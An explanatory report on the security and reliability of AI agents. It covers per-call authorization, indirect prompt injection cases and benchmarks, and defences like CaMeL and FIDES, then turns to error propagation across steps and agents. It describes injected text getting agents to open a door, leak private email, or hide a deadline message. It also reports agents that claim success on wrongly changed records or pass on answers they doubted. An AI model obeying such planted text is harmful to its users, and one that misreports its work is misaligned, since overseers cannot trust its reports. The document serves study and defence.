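The confused deputy problem occurs when someone gets a program to use its legitimate authority on behalf of a person who lacks that authority.

Norm Hardy named the confused deputy problem in 1988 with a story about a compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable software. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could choose where it saved debugging information, and one user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory. He had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing data. The request did not specify whether the compiler should use its own permission or the user's.

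An agent is in a similar position. It may hold the company's credentials, act for a customer and read text from strangers, all in one context. Surapani and colleagues add that the improper request can be hidden in a document or email, which the next section covers.

They sort everyone and everything involved into five layers. In a shop's support chat, layer 0 is the customer, who makes the request. Layer 1 is the operator, here the shop, which chooses the tools and sets the rules. Layer 2 is the main agent, layer 3 its sub-agents, and layer 4 the tool endpoints, such as the order system or the inbox.

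Authority should pass down through these layers and narrow as it goes, while information comes back up. The agent needs permission to read the inbox at layer 4, but nobody has authorized the text it finds there as instructions.

Surapani and colleagues want to base each decision on both whether the delegated authority covers the action and where the text that prompted it came from. The source of the text is much harder to establish, because a model combines everything in its context and can't be relied on to report which sentence led to which tool call.

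### Why check every tool call?

Surapani and colleagues argue that an enforcement point outside the model should decide whether to allow an action when the agent makes the tool call. If a company approves everything at the start of a session, it doesn't yet know which calls the agent will make. Hiding some tools from the agent doesn't limit what it can do with the others. And if the company only reviews the log afterwards, the refund or deletion has already happened.

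Surapani and colleagues accept that training models to respect permissions reduces the number of bad calls, and they recommend it as a first filter. But training doesn't solve the problem of repeated attempts described in the first section. Silverlock argues that rules written into a prompt are not a boundary either, because someone can talk their way past them.

I'd-like-to-return-this requests in a support chat are a good test of the argument. Suppose a shop allows its agent to make refunds of up to 100 dollars. A customer, Ana, logs in and reports that the headphones from order 5521 arrived broken. The agent swaps two digits and writes this call:

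`{"tool": "refund_order", "order": "5512", "amount": 40}`

Order 5512 belongs to another customer. Before the money moves, the shop's software could make the following checks.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Is the token genuine and current? | Yes |
| Is it valid for the order system? | Yes |
| Does its scope include refunds? | Yes |
| Is the amount within the agent's limit? | Yes |
| Does the order belong to the customer who is logged in? | No, so the software refuses the call |

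Only the last check catches the mistake. It needs the identity of the logged-in customer and the owner of order 5512, which may be in different places. Surapani and colleagues describe this as a general trade-off. An enforcement point near the model has access to more of the task but is easier to bypass. Moving it closer to the data makes it harder to bypass, but often leaves only the credential holder's identity to check.

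The shop's order system records who placed order 5512. If the agent calls it with a service identity, though, the system receives only the name "support-agent", which may refund any order. If the agent has a token that names Ana as the subject, the order system can reject the call itself, much as it would if she typed someone else's order number into the website. Without such a token, the shop can wrap the refund tool in a small program that looks up the order and compares its owner with the customer in the login session.

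Ana's identity has to come from her login. If the refund tool had a "customer" field for the model to fill in, the model could enter the other customer's number along with the wrong order, and the two would match. Surapani and colleagues warn that any rule has this weakness if it relies on facts supplied by the model it is supposed to control.

The refusal goes back as text to the agent, which can then reread the conversation and try order 5521. The enforcement point should also record the customer, the agent, the attempted refund and the rule that blocked it. Silverlock calls for such records to come from the software that enforces the rules. An investigator then doesn't have to rely on the model's own account, such as the "confession" at PocketOS.

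The ownership check covers only whether the order is Ana's, so it will approve her refund even if her headphones work perfectly. To guard against that, the shop would need another rule, such as requiring proof of return, or an employee to review the claim.

### When the answer reaches other people

Most permission checks happen when an agent fetches data, but the people who read its answer may not be allowed to see that data. Okta, which sells identity software, gives the example of a finance chief who adds an agent to a channel on Slack, the workplace chat service. A junior analyst asks about the quarter's compensation budget, and the agent uses the finance chief's credentials to open the salary files. Every check succeeds because the finance chief is allowed to read them. The reply shows the chief executive's salary to everyone in the channel.

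Okta credits this scenario to the OpenID Foundation's paper. OAuth suits the simpler case where an app returns data to the person who authorized access.

Okta proposes that the software look up who can read the channel and fetch only what all of them are allowed to see. This would keep the salary out of the reply, but it could make the agent much less useful. In a channel with forty employees and one outside contractor, the agent could use only what the contractor may see. The check also doesn't account for people who join later, who may be able to scroll back to answers the agent wrote for a smaller group.

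The evidence that this gap has caused harm is weaker than Okta suggests. Okta presents four serious vulnerabilities from 2025 as examples of the same pattern. In three, an attacker could get an agent to send data to an outside address, and in the fourth, an attacker could impersonate a user. None involved a colleague reading information in a shared channel that they should not have seen, and checking the channel's members would not by itself have prevented any of them.

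### When permitted calls add up

An agent can also combine several permitted calls to produce a result that nobody authorized. Suppose a company lets its agent report average salaries only for groups of at least four people, to keep individual salaries private. A manager asks about a team of five, and the average is 62,000 dollars. She then asks about the four members who work in Leeds, and their average is 60,000 dollars. She can now work out that the fifth person earns 5 × 62,000 − 4 × 60,000 = 70,000 dollars.

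Database researchers have known about this kind of inference for decades. Surapani and colleagues argue that agents make the problem worse because they are built to combine information from many sources. A personal assistant with access to a calendar, location data, emails and contacts might work out a relationship that none of those sources records. Older defences, such as adding random noise to statistics, don't transfer easily to an agent that reads emails and documents.

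Several actions can be unacceptable together even if each is acceptable alone. For example, an agent with a limit of 100 dollars per refund could make five refunds of 90 dollars each. An enforcement point can prevent this fairly easily if it keeps a running total. It can also block outgoing email after the agent has opened a confidential file.

An agent's use of facts is harder to control than its use of money because nobody can list in advance every combination of facts that reveals something private. Surapani and colleagues mention limits on the number of queries, labels that track where data came from, and human approval for sensitive conclusions, but regard these as directions for research. They consider limiting how facts are combined one of the field's main unsolved problems.

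### Where the standards stand

Several pieces of a standard system for agents already exist. Token exchange and the method of tying a token to a private key are both published standards. However, MCP's rules build on OAuth 2.1, which the July specification still cites as a draft of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that develops many of the internet's technical standards.

The July revision is also the first to include Enterprise-Managed Authorization, according to the login-software company Descope. This lets a company decide centrally which services its employees' agents may connect to, so employees don't have to approve each connection themselves.

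Proposals specifically for agents are less mature. Surapani and colleagues discuss an IETF draft called AIMS, which treats an agent as a running program with delegated authority and requires systems to preserve information about the user. Silverlock describes AAuth, then in its ninth draft, as a work in progress that covers the identity of each running agent, permissions for tools, audit records and approvals that arrive later.

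The OpenID Foundation's October 2025 paper sets out an agenda and recommends existing standards, but is not itself a standard. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on agent identity and authorization in February 2026 and asked for comments, an early step in developing guidance.

The largest missing piece is a common way to describe the task a person has approved. An existing OAuth extension can carry structured details such as "refund, order 5521, 40 dollars". But the service that receives them has to know what each field means, and Surapani and colleagues find no widely adopted vocabulary for this. A shop can define fields for its own order system, but an outside payment company would have to agree to the same fields before it could enforce them.

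## How can text that an agent reads turn its access against its user?

An enforcement point that checks tokens, scopes and limits will still allow a harmful call if the agent has permission to make it. A stranger can exploit this by writing text that the agent later reads. In the invented electricity bill example from the first section, the user had asked the agent to pay her bills and its token was valid, but a hidden line in an email determined where the money went.

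Engineers call this indirect prompt injection when the text arrives through an email, a record or a web page, and direct prompt injection when the user types it. Indirect injection matters more here because the attacker doesn't need an account or have to contact the agent.

### Why a model can't reliably tell whose instructions it is reading

A language model receives its context as one sequence of text. The host marks which parts came from the operator, the user and the tools, and developers train models to give these sources different weight. But the model processes the marks as part of the same sequence, and training only makes it more likely to respect them. An agent has to interpret emails to do its job, so it may act on a request for a bank transfer in an email that an ordinary email program would only display.

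Ignoring every instruction in the material they read would make agents safer but much less useful. A user who types "do what Priya's email asks" wants the agent to follow instructions in an email. Christodorescu and colleagues note that an agent also learns how to use a tool from its documentation, which is outside text too. They separate harmful injection from useful adjustment by where the text came from and how far it changes the task. Current agents have little reliable information about where an instruction came from, so they may be unable to tell a colleague's request from an attack with the same wording.

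Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a way to bypass authorization, and therefore as a form of the confused deputy problem. If an agent follows instructions in a stranger's email, the stranger can act with the user's authority while every credential remains valid. The possible damage depends on what the agent is allowed to do at that moment, so a crude message can do as much harm as a clever one.

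Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, tested a prompt injection attack in a simulated smart home. A guest could leave messages but not open the front door, while the owner's agent could do both. When the owner asked the agent to read out the guest's messages, text from the guest could get it to open the door. Ji and colleagues found the attack practical even though the model had been specially trained to resist prompt injection.

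Injected text can also take effect much later, because some agents save notes for future sessions or search a shared document store. Surapani and colleagues warn that a stranger's text can enter those notes or documents, and that the agent can retrieve it days later as apparently trusted background, when nobody remembers the web page it came from.

### Private data, a stranger's text and a way out

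An agent can leak private data through prompt injection if it has access to that data, reads text from untrusted sources, and can send information externally. The software developer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in June 2025.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) give a typical example in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. A user asks her agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to her manager. One email in her inbox is from a stranger and contains an instruction for the agent to send another of her emails to his address.

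The leak fails if any one of the three conditions is missing. If the mailbox holds only messages from public mailing lists, the agent may obey the stranger, but he receives nothing he couldn't already read. If the mailbox is private but the software shows the agent only emails written by the project team, the stranger's text never enters the context. If the agent reads everything but an enforcement point lets it send email only to the manager, the agent may try to email the stranger, but the software refuses the call.

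Blocking every route by which an agent could send out private data is harder than it sounds. When an agent opens a web page or loads an image, it sends a request to an outside server, and the address in that request can contain private data. Even a tool that only fetches web pages can therefore leak information. An agent could also leak data by posting a comment on a public page.

Breaking the combination prevents a leak, but an agent can still do other harm. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes a test scenario in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. Text in a marketing email gets the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The user misses her deadline, even though no data leaves the inbox.

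### Three cases in company products

In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. An outsider could send an email that made Copilot leak information it could access for the recipient, such as other emails and documents, even if the recipient clicked on nothing. Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers before the disclosure and said no customers had been affected.

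In September 2025, Noma Security, another security company, disclosed a vulnerability called ForcedLeak in Agentforce, the Salesforce product for building agents that work with customer records. A stranger could submit text through a public sales enquiry form that would make the agent send customer data to an outside address when an employee later asked about the enquiry. Noma described its own demonstration, not a theft from a Salesforce customer. Salesforce responded by restricting the agent's output to a list of trusted web addresses.

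The third case involves GitHub's MCP server, which lets agents work with code repositories. In May 2025, the company Invariant Labs used test repositories to show that an issue posted in a public repository could lead a developer's agent to copy information from the developer's private repositories into the public one. The agent used access the developer had given it, so Invariant Labs did not attribute the leak to a bug in the server's code that GitHub could patch. It recommended limiting an agent to one repository per session.

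All three products had access to private data, read text from outside sources and could send data out. The companies that found the problems sell security products, so they benefit from attention to such problems, but the fixes by Microsoft and Salesforce support the first two reports. Christodorescu and colleagues also describe eleven attacks on products including ChatGPT, Cursor and Claude Code, and classify most of them as failures to control where information flows.

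None of the three disclosures established that a criminal had used the method. That is only mildly reassuring, because such a theft would be hard to notice. The log would show an agent reading files it was allowed to read, and the injected text can also include an instruction to hide the theft. Dziemian and colleagues included concealment in their test, and attackers achieved it thousands of times.

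### How often attacks succeed

The largest public test is a recurring competition run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security weaknesses. In the round that Dziemian and colleagues describe, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from 2025, and 8,648 of them, about 3%, succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more resistant.

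The participants had advantages that a real attacker would often lack. They could read the conversation before writing their text, and they knew exactly which tool call they wanted. However, each attack had to work within a single turn, so they couldn't adjust the text after the agent replied and try again in the same conversation. Successful attacks came in at a roughly constant rate during the competition, so the participants had apparently not run out of methods. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped write the paper, as did staff from the British and American government AI institutes, which received the full data.

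Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times in 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Developers now test new models on attacks collected from these rounds and publish the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany a model's release. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the comparison from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a similar test with 1,810 attacks. In both tests, an attack counts as successful if at least one of 15 attempts works.

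| Model | Published by | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark | Anthropic | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic | 20.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 27.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's result was 20.0% in one test and 27.0% in the other. The attacks or the test conditions must have differed, so we can't conclude that Opus 5 is four times as resistant as Astra. Within each test, the newer model did much better than its predecessor. An outside company supplied the attacks, but each developer chose what to publish about its own model.

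An attack is much more likely to succeed if it can be repeated. As the first section explained, a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 63% over 100 independent attempts. Real attempts are not fully independent, so this simple formula tends to overstate the risk from many attempts. In a 2025 test reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. The last figure would have been 99% if the attempts had been independent. It was probably lower because some scenarios were easy to attack and others were very hard. Even so, 63% is far too high for an agent that can move money.

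How often attacks succeed also depends on the agent's task. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment failed. When the same model operated a graphical interface by looking at the screen and clicking, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the figure was 78.6%. Agents that use a browser are especially exposed because, as Anthropic notes, they can visit addresses, fill in forms, click buttons and download files.

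Anthropic has since reported a large improvement for browsers. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.8 in a browser had a success rate of about 31% before additional safeguards. For Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of what browser agents encounter, that result would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2%. The sample was not random, and new attacks may differ from those the testers tried.

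### What training and filters can do

Developers reduce these rates partly through training. OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red to produce injected instructions and trains its models to resist them while completing the user's task. In OpenAI's internal test of indirect attacks, the share that succeeded fell from 3.77% to 0.21% with Astra.

If each attempt had a 0.21% chance of success, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 3% of the time. Gray Swan's attacks on Astra succeeded 8.5% of the time. The tests differ in many ways, but one plausible reason for the gap is that OpenAI used the GPT-Red approach to both train and test the model. A model may become better at resisting familiar attacks than unfamiliar ones devised by outsiders. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports similar unevenness in the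 earlier GPT-5.6 models, which resisted attacks typed directly into the chat better than those that arrived through tools.

Filters, a second partial defence, inspect incoming text or the agent's behaviour and try to remove or block anything suspicious. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's safeguards reduced the success rate of single attacks against Opus 4.8 in a coding environment from 7.03% to 2.09%. For Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface, safeguards reduced the chance of a successful attack within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. A safeguard that stops most single attacks may therefore be much less useful against someone who can try many times.

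An attacker can phrase the same instruction in endless ways, and a filter that blocks everything resembling an instruction will also block ordinary business emails. Surapani and colleagues add that even a perfect detector would show only whether untrusted instructions were present, not whether the user had authorized the resulting action.

The Decoder reports that OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The later figures for Opus 5 and Astra give good reason to expect fewer successful attacks, but a company cannot infer from them the most damage a successful attack could do.

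### CaMeL: planning before reading

Some researchers no longer rely on the model to recognise an attack. CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, keeps outside text away from the model that chooses the actions. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to divide the work between two models.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him the time of a meeting. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how CaMeL would handle a task like this. A privileged model reads the user's request, but not the chat messages, and writes a short program for the whole task. In simplified form, it might look like this:

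```
messages = read_channel("general")
address = quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", messages)
send_message(address, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program. On the second line, a quarantined model with no access to tools reads the messages and returns an address. A hostile message in the channel cannot add a fourth line, because the privileged model finished writing the program before anything read the channel.

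The hostile message can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its source and who may read it, and the interpreter checks these labels against a policy before each tool call. For example, a policy might require every recipient's address to come from a trusted source. This would block the attacker's address, but also Bob's real one, which came from the same channel. The user would have to confirm the address or let the agent take it from her contacts.

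CaMeL guarantees that the agent's tool calls follow a plan based only on the user's request and other trusted information. Outside text can influence which branch of the plan the program takes, such as whether it sends a reminder because an invoice is overdue, but it can't add a branch. The guarantee doesn't depend on how persuasive the text is, so repeated attempts don't weaken it.

The drawback is that the privileged model has to plan without access to the content the agent will retrieve. It needs the format of each tool's output in advance, and it can't easily handle a request such as "do whatever the email asks". *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises the original results favourably, reporting that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a standard test of agents under prompt injection, with comparable task performance.

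CaMeL lowered success rates more in later tests. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, applied it to systems in which a main agent delegates work to sub-agents. On 112 multi-step professional tasks, it lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average drop was 13.4 points. Better models seem to plan better without seeing the data, so the drop may continue to shrink. But these tests included no policies on the labelled values, and a company that added such policies would probably see some more tasks fail.

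In a separate test with injected attacks, CaMeL reduced the attacks' average success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of the 12.9% came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5, even without CaMeL. But in the Gray Swan test that Anthropic reported, attackers succeeded against GPT-5.5 20.8% of the time within 15 attempts. A fixed set of known attacks therefore makes a current model look safer than it is, and can hide the benefit of a defence like CaMeL.

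The attacks that still worked all used a gap between agents. In one demonstration, a main agent got details of job applicants from a database agent and asked a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague. Each agent used CaMeL. The main agent treated the database text as untrusted, but put it into its request to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole request, including a line planted in the database, as its user's instruction, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

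Peters-Gill and colleagues closed this gap by sending instructions and data separately. The notification agent's planning model receives only the instruction "send the provided content to the recipient", while the content remains in a variable the model can't read. No attack in their test succeeded against this version. The share of tasks completed fell by another 3.2 percentage points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models.

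### Following information with labels

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft developed a related system called FIDES. It applies information-flow control, an older security method that tracks where data came from and where it may go. Each piece of data carries an integrity label, which records whether its source is trusted, and a confidentiality label, which records who may read it.

When an agent combines data, the result gets the stricter label. A summary of one trusted and one untrusted email is untrusted. If Ana, Ben and Chris may read one document, and Ben, Chris and Dora may read another, only Ben and Chris may read a summary of both:

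{Ana, Ben, Chris} ∩ {Ben, Chris, Dora} = {Ben, Chris}

Software outside the model then applies fixed rules to these labels. In the earlier project summary example, the stranger's email makes the agent's context untrusted. A rule can then block the agent from sending email to outside addresses, regardless of what the model writes.

With a basic agent, one untrusted email could block all important actions for the rest of the session. FIDES avoids some of this blocking by storing untrusted text in variables outside the main model's context. If the task requires a fact from such a variable, a quarantined model can return it in a restricted form, such as a date or a yes-or-no answer, which leaves little room for a hidden instruction.

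Costa and colleagues report that FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo when they applied suitable rules. Without the rules, practical attacks still worked, so hiding text in variables was not enough by itself. With the rules on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent using GPT-4o and 16% more using OpenAI's o1. With the rules off, the extra machinery reduced completed tasks by 6.3%. These models are now old, and FIDES's developers ran the test themselves.

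Ji and colleagues report even better results for their own system, SEAgent, which records how information moves between agents and tools and checks those movements against fixed rules. No attack succeeded in their tests, and the system completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent. However, Ji and colleagues assume that the tools come from a trusted supplier and that someone has labelled them correctly. In a company that adds new MCP servers every week, this labelling could take a lot of work and be prone to error.

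Surapani and colleagues suggest a simpler rule, under which an agent loses its permission to write as soon as it reads untrusted text and needs fresh authorization to regain it. This could be practical for an agent that mostly reads and seldom acts, but an agent that answers customers' emails all day would need approval for almost every reply. Costa and colleagues warn that people who receive too many such requests start to approve them without much thought.

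All these designs leave an attacker some influence over the content of an answer. Suppose an agent uses a quarantined model to check whether a supplier's invoice matches the order, and its plan is to pay if the answer is yes. Text in the invoice could produce a false yes. The company would then pay for goods it never received, even though the agent followed its plan and the attacker neither added an action nor redirected the payment. To prevent this, the payment software itself would have to compare the invoice with the delivery record.

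## How does one wrong step spread?

Agents also make mistakes when no one is attacking them, and one mistake can affect every later step. The risk grows quickly as the task gets longer.

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, and a mistake in one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another. The chance that all n steps go right is pⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of steps right will complete 20 steps without an error about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). Over 100 steps, this falls to about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰). To complete 100 steps without an error 99% of the time, the agent could average only about one mistake per 10,000 steps.

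Imperfect checks can help a lot. Suppose a check catches nine errors in ten and the agent corrects them. The share of steps left wrong then falls from one in 100 to one in 1,000, and the chance of 100 correct steps rises from 37% to about 90% (0.999¹⁰⁰). But the check has to catch the kind of errors the agent makes. If a second copy of the same model checks an invoice, it may misread the same smudged digit that the agent misread.

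### Why errors are not independent

The formula assumes that errors are independent, but agents' errors rarely are. Agents sometimes do better than the formula predicts because they repair their mistakes. For example, an agent that types a wrong order number may get an error message, look up the right number and try again. But an agent can also build on a mistake that is still in its context.

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents build on false information. They gave 14 models three tools: a web search, a sub-agent that summarised documents, and a program that ran code. They then altered the tools' results so that, for example, a search named a former German chancellor as the current one. When the false result was plausible, agents repeated it in their final answer 68.0% of the time with web search, 40.1% with the sub-agent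 and 35.5% with the code tool.

Some of this is reasonable, since an agent usually searches for things it doesn't know. But the models also repeated false search results for 56.4% of the questions they had answered correctly without searching. In a smaller test of four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, the figure was 33% to 40%.

An agent can pass on an error even after detecting it. Some models questioned the false result in their written reasoning and stated the correct answer there, but still gave the user the wrong one without a warning.

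The damage was greater when agents had to look up a fact and then calculate with it. Six models got over 98% of these tasks right on average when both tools worked, but only 20% to 26% when both returned false results. Yang and colleagues altered the results on purpose, so their figures don't measure how often tools fail.

### Getting the same task right every time

A company that uses an agent for refunds needs it to handle the same kind of request correctly every time. tau-bench, a 2024 test of customer-service agents, measures this with pass^k, the share of tasks an agent completes in all k attempts. In each task, a model simulates the customer, the agent looks up and changes records under the company's rules, and software checks the result.

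*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that GPT-4o succeeded 61% of the time on a single attempt at tau-bench's retail tasks, and completed 25% of the tasks on all eight attempts. If every attempt at every task had the same independent 61% chance of success, it would have completed only about 2% of the tasks on all eight (0.61⁸). Some tasks must therefore have been reliably easy for the agent and others much harder.

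GPT-4o is an old model, and tau-bench has known faults. The benchmark's developers and others have corrected many of its tasks, but *J-tau* (2026) finds that some still have no solution or no single correct answer.

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 507 business tasks in a system called Thinkingbox. The tasks cover retail, travel, car insurance, a bank's internal IT support, and IT and personnel support at a consulting firm. An agent may have to ask for missing information, follow a long policy and change several records. It passes only if it makes every required change and no others. Each model attempted every task 20 times.

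| Model | Average success on one attempt | Tasks completed on all 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Kimi-K3 was about nine points behind Opus 5 on a single attempt, but 30 points behind when agents had to succeed on all 20 attempts. Qwen3.8-27B completed 89% of the tasks at least once, but on about 78% of all tasks it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. A company that tried each task once would therefore learn little about how the agent would perform later. GPT-6 Astra, which is newer than most of the other models, succeeded on 58.3% of single attempts.

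In about 80% of failures, averaged across models, the agent didn't recover from a tool error or a failed lookup, and sometimes continued as if the action had worked. In another 10%, it changed a record but left it in the wrong state, sometimes while reporting success. These wrong records are especially likely to cause further errors, because no error message warns the next system that reads them. This kind of failure made up 28% of the total for the older model o3-pro but only 2% for Opus 5. Li and colleagues assigned each failure to one main category, so some of the other failures may have left wrong records too.

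Most of the research team worked at Microsoft, some of them as interns. The records were invented and the simulated customers were cooperative, so an agent might do worse with real records and customers.

The non-profit METR measures reliability differently, by the length of task a model can complete. It estimates how long each task would take a skilled person, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more for 50% success and about 3 hours for 80%. The 16-hour figure is at the limit of what METR can measure with its tasks.

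If the model made errors at a constant rate over time, a 50% horizon of 16 hours would imply an 80% horizon of about 5 hours. The measured 80% horizon is only 3 hours, probably because some short tasks are hard for the model for reasons other than length. A company that needs 99% reliability would have to give the agent tasks much shorter than 3 hours, or check its work along the way.

### How an error outlives its task

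A wrong answer in a chat may do no further harm once the conversation ends. The error lasts longer if an AI agent saves it in a record that people and programs later treat as fact. Another agent may copy the error into its own work, or the error may trigger an automatic action such as a payment.

Suppose a small furniture maker signs a maintenance contract for its saws. In January, the supplier sends a 2,400-euro invoice for one quarter. An agent misreads the invoice and saves the charge as monthly, but every program after that works as intended.

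| Where the error goes | What happens | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier record | The agent saves "2,400 euros per month" | Software compares the entry with the contract |
| Payment | The payment program sends 2,400 euros in January, February and March | The program refuses to pay in February because there is no new invoice |
| Forecast | A second agent predicts maintenance costs of 28,800 euros for the year | Software compares the forecast with last year's costs |
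| Decision | The owner postpones hiring a carpenter to save money | An employee checks the largest increase against the original contract |

By the end of March, the company has paid 7,200 euros instead of 2,400. The forecast is also 19,200 euros too high, since the contract costs only 9,600 euros a year. If an employee doubts the forecast and checks it against the payments, the two will agree, but only because both come from the same wrong entry.

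The comparison with the contract takes the least work overall of these checks because it prevents all the later damage. An employee who corrects the supplier record in April still has to recover 4,800 euros, rerun the forecast and tell the owner that he could have hired the carpenter.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar failure. Several agents worked in sequence to estimate a probability, and the later ones gave a confident figure without checking whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence.

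### Documents that lose content with each edit

An agent can also spread an error by editing the same document many times. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested this for Microsoft Research in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*. They gave 19 models real documents from 52 fields, including accounting ledgers, recipes, music notation and computer programs.

Each test used pairs of edits that should cancel out. For example, a model split a ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merged them back into one file in date order in a new session. A perfect editor would return the original ledger. Software compared the two versions by meaning, so "200 g of butter" and "0.2 kg of butter" counted as the same. After ten such pairs, or 20 edits, about half of the documents' content was missing or wrong, on average across all models.

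The best three models preserved more, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 80.9%, Claude Opus 4.6 at 73.1% and GPT 5.4 at 71.5%. GPT 5.4 had preserved 94.3% after the first two edits. If it had kept losing the same share with every two edits, only about 56% would have remained at the end (0.943¹⁰). Its losses slowed, probably because some documents were easy to preserve while others lost much of their content early.

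About 80% of the damage came from occasional large failures, in which a document lost at least ten percentage points in a single pair of edits. Half of the Opus 4.6 test runs had at least one such failure within 20 edits. Spot checks are risky because a user may review several perfect edits and stop checking just before a bad one. The strongest models tended to alter content instead of deleting it, so a ledger could have the right number of entries but the wrong amounts.

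Models preserved longer documents less well. After 20 edits, GPT 5.4 preserved 91.4% of documents of about 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 words), but only 59.9% of documents ten times as long. The four models tested with basic tools for handling files and running code did about six points worse on average when they had them. They often rewrote files by hand even when they could have changed them with a program. The main exception to the losses was programs written in Python, which 17 of the 19 models preserved almost completely.

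Microsoft's later clarification, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, describes the experiment as a stress test and points out that commercial systems can add checks and specialised tools. This is a fair objection, since few people would let a model edit a ledger 20 times without looking at it. But Microsoft sells such systems, and the clarification gives no figures for how well they preserve documents. Newer models may also do better, since the November 2024 version of GPT 4o preserved only 14.7% in the test, compared with 71.5% for GPT 5.4, from March 2026.

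*DocOps* (2026) provides similar evidence using a different method. On its 210 document tasks, agents did substantially worse when they had to keep track of more changes across steps.

### When agents pass work to one another

Many companies divide work among several agents, partly in the hope that they will catch each other's mistakes. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studied seven such systems on more than 200 tasks and found that they often did little better than a single agent. With help from six experts, the researchers classified the failures into 14 types in three groups. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) cites a breakdown in which about 42% of failures come from unclear tasks and roles, about 37% from poor coordination between agents, and the rest from inadequate checks or stopping at the wrong time.

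The models in these systems are now old. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a newer classification that follows errors through several rounds of discussion, including whether agents recover from an error or come to agree on it. But it includes only discussions that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't show how often discussion fixes a mistake.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, measured how a single planted false claim spreads through six common multi-agent systems. On average, between 82% and 100% of the agents had adopted the claim by the end, depending on how they were connected.

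Xie and colleagues describe this spread in much the same way as an infection. Let β be the chance that an agent adopts the claim from another agent whose work it reads, and δ the chance that it drops the claim again in the next round. If every agent reads the work of k others, the claim initially spreads when

βk > δ

For a group without a central coordinator, they estimated β at 0.37 and δ at 0.025. Because β is much larger than δ, the claim would spread even if each agent read the work of only one other. Agents that accepted the claim rarely gave it up. The formula is less useful for a one-way chain such as the maintenance contract, where no agent reads later work. An error there can reach the last program without spreading back.

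A central agent that checks the other agents' work can limit how much errors grow. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 combinations of models, tasks and ways to organise agents. By its measure, errors grew by a factor of 17.2 when agents worked separately and their results were simply combined, but by a factor of 4.4 when a central agent checked the results first. These exact figures probably won't apply to other systems, because the study's statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in performance.

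Kim and colleagues also found that the benefit of extra agents depends heavily on the task. On financial analysis, agents with a central coordinator performed 80.8% better than a single agent. On planning tasks where each step depends on the one before, every multi-agent design performed 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Processing an invoice is closer to the planning tasks, so a company may be better off with one agent and a separate check on its work.

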